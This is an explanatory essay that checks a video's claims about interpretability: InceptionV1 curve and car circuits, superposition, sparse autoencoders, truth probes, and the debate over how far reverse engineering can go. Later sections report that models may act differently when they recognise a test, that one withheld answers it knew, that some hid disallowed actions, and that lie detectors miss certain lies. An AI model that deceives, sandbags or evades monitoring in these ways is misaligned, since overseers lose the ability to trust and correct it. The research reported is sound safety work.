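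*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises two objections to the diagram. First, the diagram includes no justification for choosing those connections over the others, and no measure of how much of the neuron's behaviour survives when only those are kept. Second, it explains the car neuron through wheels and windows, which need explaining in turn. The curve work answers the second objection by going all the way back to the pixels, but the car circuit does not.

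Frost also stops one layer too early. Olah and colleagues expected to find a better car detector in the next layer. Instead, the network took a neuron that responded only to cars and spread its connections over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, mixing its signal with something unrelated.

### Neurons with several meanings

Such mixing produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Frost also lists fox faces. Images optimised to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, with nothing in between, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle shape shared by cats and cars.

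Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and you can't tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

Frost says that nobody knows why cars and cats share a neuron, though he suggests that the two are unlikely to appear in the same image. That is close to the leading explanation, superposition, which he never names. He describes the network as cramming several features into one neuron. In superposition, each feature is also spread over several neurons, and the network can represent more features than it has neurons. Olah asks whether some features go unnoticed because they are always small parts of many neurons. Going through the neurons one at a time, as Frost does, would miss such features.

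Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* studied the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. A simple case has three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in each pair are the outputs of the two neurons, which in this toy can be negative. To read a feature back, multiply the neurons' outputs by that feature's two numbers, add the products, and apply a ReLU:

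| Active features | Neuron outputs | A, B, C before the ReLU | A, B, C after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature on its own comes back perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference from the other two. Two together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in one image in a hundred, two or more coincide in about 1 per cent of the images that contain any of them, compared with 57 per cent if each appears in half of all images. Dogs and cars don't often appear in the same photograph, so a network can store them in the same neurons with little loss.

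A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. The toy example also leaves out that real features are often correlated, and that overlap between related features can help the network instead of harming it.

### Pulling the features apart

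If superposition is the explanation, the thing to look for is directions across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. It takes the activations of a layer and rewrites them as a sum:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons. Each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. There are usually several times more directions than neurons, and training chooses them to make this as small as possible:

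squared error of the sum + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalizes the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few of them. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

The two-neuron toy model shows why this can recover the original features. When only B is active, the neurons output −0.5 and 0.87. Describing that point with directions along the two neurons' axes takes a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a direction that points at B takes only 1. Over many examples, the set of directions that requires the least total strength is the one that matches the features.

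Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to the network's early layers in June 2024, the month the video came out. For mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as neurons and trained only on the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no neuron had matched well.

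Gorton also decomposed one of the neurons that respond to curves in two orientations (numbered 359 in the text and 349 in a caption). It split mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The feature that responded to both curves weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the former was an artefact, but it did not disappear.

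A third example was a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side, which split into a general boundary feature and a furry one. Gorton calls the study a very early report and does not try to show systematically that these examples are typical. Gorton also found that a popular software version of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one layer, enough to change the network's behaviour significantly, so anyone repeating the work has reason to check their copy.

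Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had hindered the original project. This type of autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input, here 32, instead of using a penalty λ. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed a feature for animal faces, which then feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. This looks a lot like the dog-head circuit, but with features in place of neurons. However, Bozoukov used a rough method to trace it, removing one feature's typical activations and looking for the closest match to what changed in the next layer. The paper also gives only examples.

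### One curve feature or many?

Gorton's result suggests that the curve family has more members than the ten neurons. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, think that counting members is a mistake. Cammarata also worked on this study. Its method groups directions into blocks and penalizes the number of active blocks, but lets activations vary freely within each one. A single block of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the position within the block gave the angle. On this view, the neurons and Gorton's features are parts of one continuous feature.

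They then broke the block's response down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as a curve turns through a full circle. The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation, or 89 per cent in total. The second wave is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, which would explain why some curve neurons in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

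A block with 16 directions has room for many shapes, so it is not very surprising that one block could hold all the orientations. The concentration in three waves is more informative, because Fel and colleagues found that it was far from what a random baseline gives. The original tests still hold, since 3b:379 does respond to curves. But when a curve detector seems to be missing, the network may still represent that curve without having a single neuron for it.

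### Do other networks learn the same features?

Frost says that curve detectors "seem to basically show up in all image detectors". This comes from the third claim of Olah and colleagues, which is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality). They found curve detectors in four well-known networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether the pattern would extend beyond a few simple features, and Frost keeps some of that caution by saying "seem to".

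Comparing networks neuron by neuron can make them look less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, point out that two networks may have the same features but mix them differently across their neurons. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its best match in the other carries that feature and two more in equal parts, the correlation between the two neurons is only 1/√3, about 0.58. The researchers trained identical networks from different random starting weights and compared the features found by sparse autoencoders instead of the neurons. This raised the measured similarity in the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet. In toy networks, it raised similarity sharply for the two larger sizes but lowered it for the smallest, possibly because those networks had fewer features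 in common to begin with.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one set of features to describe several vision models at once. Many of the features were active in all the models and important to each, though some were specific to DINOv2. Using one set for every model is bound to favour shared features, so the result is better evidence that they exist than of how common they are.

The best evidence for that is a much larger comparison of 162 models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). For each model, the researchers measured how similar the late-layer activations were across 22,248 photographs of objects, then reduced those similarities to 50 dimensions. They scored how reliably each dimension reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated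 runs on the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the best dimension reached 64 per cent of the possible score.

People could make sense of nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, which were mostly about kinds of object, such as animals or food, but not of 78 per cent of the least shared ones. The least shared dimensions mattered just as much to each model's similarities, so a catalogue of shared, readable features would leave out much of what any one model represents. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

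These results support a weaker form of universality, in which networks share some features and differ in many others. They provide little evidence about curve detectors, which belong to much earlier layers than the ones Mahner and colleagues mainly studied. They also don't test the claim about circuits. Olah and colleagues had proposed testing it by finding matching features over several layers of different networks, then checking whether the weights between those features had the same structure. All three later studies compared activations, not weights.

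## What the video says this research is for, and how its claims have held up

Frost gives his reasons for studying neurons and circuits in only a few sentences at the start and end of the script. He says that neural networks are used in hiring, healthcare and criminal justice, and that many experts think they might one day pose existential risks.

The claim about experts is sound. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Criminal justice is a weaker example. COMPAS, the best-known program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, works from a questionnaire. Outsiders struggle to check it mainly because its maker keeps the formula secret, and better ways of reading neurons wouldn't change that.

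### From understanding to safety

Frost says little about why understanding a model would make it safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that argument in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Training might unintentionally give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testing the model's behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. An examiner who could read the model's computation would not have to rely on its answers.

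He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that developers would use to scan a model, fix any problems with further training, and scan it again. He also thinks that seeing inside models might let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically instead of one at a time. It could also make AI usable for tasks such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

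A partial view of a model may be enough to find a problem, such as a plan to deceive someone, but showing that there are no such problems requires a nearly complete view. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* made this point in 2022 and suggested that listing all of a model's features would be a promising way to gain confidence that it has no such problems. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The list would therefore be roughly 3 per cent complete at best.

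### Eye scans and board games

Frost's opening example comes from a study published in 2018 by Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google. They trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two separate groups. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that if you pick a man and a woman at random, the network ranks them correctly 97 per cent of the time. They were much less accurate at predicting a major cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70.

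Frost says the AI "somehow" also learned to tell people's sex, as though this were a by-product, but the researchers gave the network each patient's sex as a label during training. The surprise was that the photographs contained this information at all, since eye doctors can't normally see it.

Later studies have narrowed down where it is. Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) trained another network to do the task, and it was 85 per cent accurate on healthy eyes but 69 per cent accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a network that scores small patches of the photograph separately and averages the results. It did as well as a standard network, so the overall layout of the eye can't matter much. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and most of that for "female" came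 from the macula, the area around the fovea. It remained unclear exactly what differs in those patches, so Frost's "We're not entirely sure" is fair.

He is less careful when he says that we didn't teach AIs chess, Go and Atari games by showing them human experts. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict human players' moves, from about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing itself. The claim is true of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games in 2017 and beat the earlier version 100–0, and of its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess. Researchers have since recovered a little of what AlphaZero learned. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from its activations and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions, and all four got better at solving positions of that kind.

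### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Near the end, Frost mentions an OpenAI project "to use GPT-4 to interpret all the neurons in GPT-2", but doesn't give the result. Steven Bills and colleagues published the result in May 2023. GPT-4 processed passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each description's score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

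A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and also sorted the curve images by hand, now says that his team found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Jing Huang and colleagues later tested some of the top-scoring explanations and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

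Descriptions have improved a great deal since then. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6, an open-weight language model, before describing them. A second model could then use a description to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was rather easy, though, because it only required telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. The description "Colorado" would make that easy for a neuron that fires on Colorado, but also for one that fires on American states in general.

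Their other test is harder to pass with a vague description. They switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, the replacements repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the procedure could have repaired.

### What a model "thinks is true"

Frost also says that researchers can ask a language model a question and "read off what it thinks is true from the inside", often more accurately than the model answers. This comes from work by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1, to make this as small as possible:

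(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second penalises the probe for outputting 0.5. The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are correct. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe beat the models' own answers by an average of 4 per cent.

The trouble is that truth is not the only thing that fits the formula. Suppose the question is whether a whale is a fish, and the text mentions that someone called Alice thinks it is:

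| What the probe tracks | p_yes | p_no | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula equally well. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method tended to find that opinion. They concluded that it picks out whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

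Frost goes too far in concluding that "language models aren't telling us what they know". A probe can beat a model's answers simply because the question was badly worded for that model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives better evidence of withholding. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly, but when the user first hinted at a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. That is about what guessing would give, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong answer. Turning down a single feature linked to refusal raised its accuracy to 93 per cent, so the model could still work out most of the answers.

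More recent probes learn from labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one that caught between 95 and 99 per cent of a model's deceptive responses when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. But *Liars' Bench*, a collection of more than 72,000 lies and honest answers released later that year, showed that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially where a reader could not tell from the transcript that the model was lying, which is where a probe would be most useful.

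### Language models in late 2026

Anthropic published its catalogue of 30 million features, which it found using sparse autoencoders, in May 2024, a few weeks before the video. Researchers could also use these features to change the model's behavior. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

However, the catalogue was a poor substitute for the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's version usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, or even a hundredth. Studying a circuit means doing this at several layers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages,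 and gave them lower priority. Anthropic has kept using them and described them as "a valuable tool" in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, comes closest to repeating the InceptionV1 work on language models. It follows how features lead to other features as the model produces an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result.

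Some of the tools are now used to help decide whether a model is fit to release. Amodei describes a rehearsal in which one team secretly trained a flaw into a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. By 2026, Anthropic was using such tools in real audits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy has trouble rebuilding the activation.

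During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt activation, so a description can be readable and still wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

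Anthropic's team has also changed its aims. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

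One reason for this research is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so someone has to investigate why.

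In his essay, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That year is a few weeks away, and Lindsey still says it is urgent to improve and evaluate methods for monitoring a model's activations.

### Is complete reverse engineering worth pursuing?

Cammarata thinks the field gave up too early. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis and which revisits the examples in Frost's video. The circuit in which a car feature spreads over dog neurons was the only one of its kind that he and Olah published, and the only one he ever saw. Superposition would require something later in the network to read the car back out of those neurons, and Cammarata now says nothing does. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layers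 to problems with its architecture. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none in the original.

He also proposes that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. It is less obvious how a V shape would explain the furry legs that also activate the neuron. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the number depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

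The retrained network is his best evidence, because it shows that changing the architecture can remove most of the confusion without making the network bigger. It doesn't show that anyone can verify what a large language model will do. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a decision. Goodfire also has money at stake, since it has been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial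 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once did the kind of work that Cammarata wants more of. In 2023, he and colleagues fully reverse-engineered a small network that had learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They showed how the network went from memorising answers to computing them with sines and cosines. Frost probably has this work in mind when he mentions research on how models start to generalise.

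By December 2025, Nanda had changed his approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team has been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own work, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. He wants researchers to pick a task with a measurable result, such as finding the hidden goal in a deliberately flawed model, and try the simplest methods first. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods.

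That is good evidence about which tools to try first, but it is little evidence about whether the older goal is impossible. The simple methods also don't replace that goal. A probe for deception may detect a lie, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is honest.

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, shares Frost's worry but rejects the bottom-up method. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of a model whose weights fill terabytes, and that it will tend to omit unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

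They also point to past failures. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on a different set of texts. Some of the other failures on the list are less relevant here. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision, but don't try to reverse-engineer the weights.

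The argument about length depends on one person having to hold the explanation in their head. Tigges and colleagues' agents suggest that machines could instead search a very long explanation for the parts that matter, though people would then have to trust the machines. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, then find and adjust the ones that correspond to traits such as honesty. In practice, this is close to the probing and steering that Nanda now recommends. The descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit also start from whole activations instead of single neurons, so even the most useful recent results give only limited support to the neuron-by-neuron approach in Frost's video.
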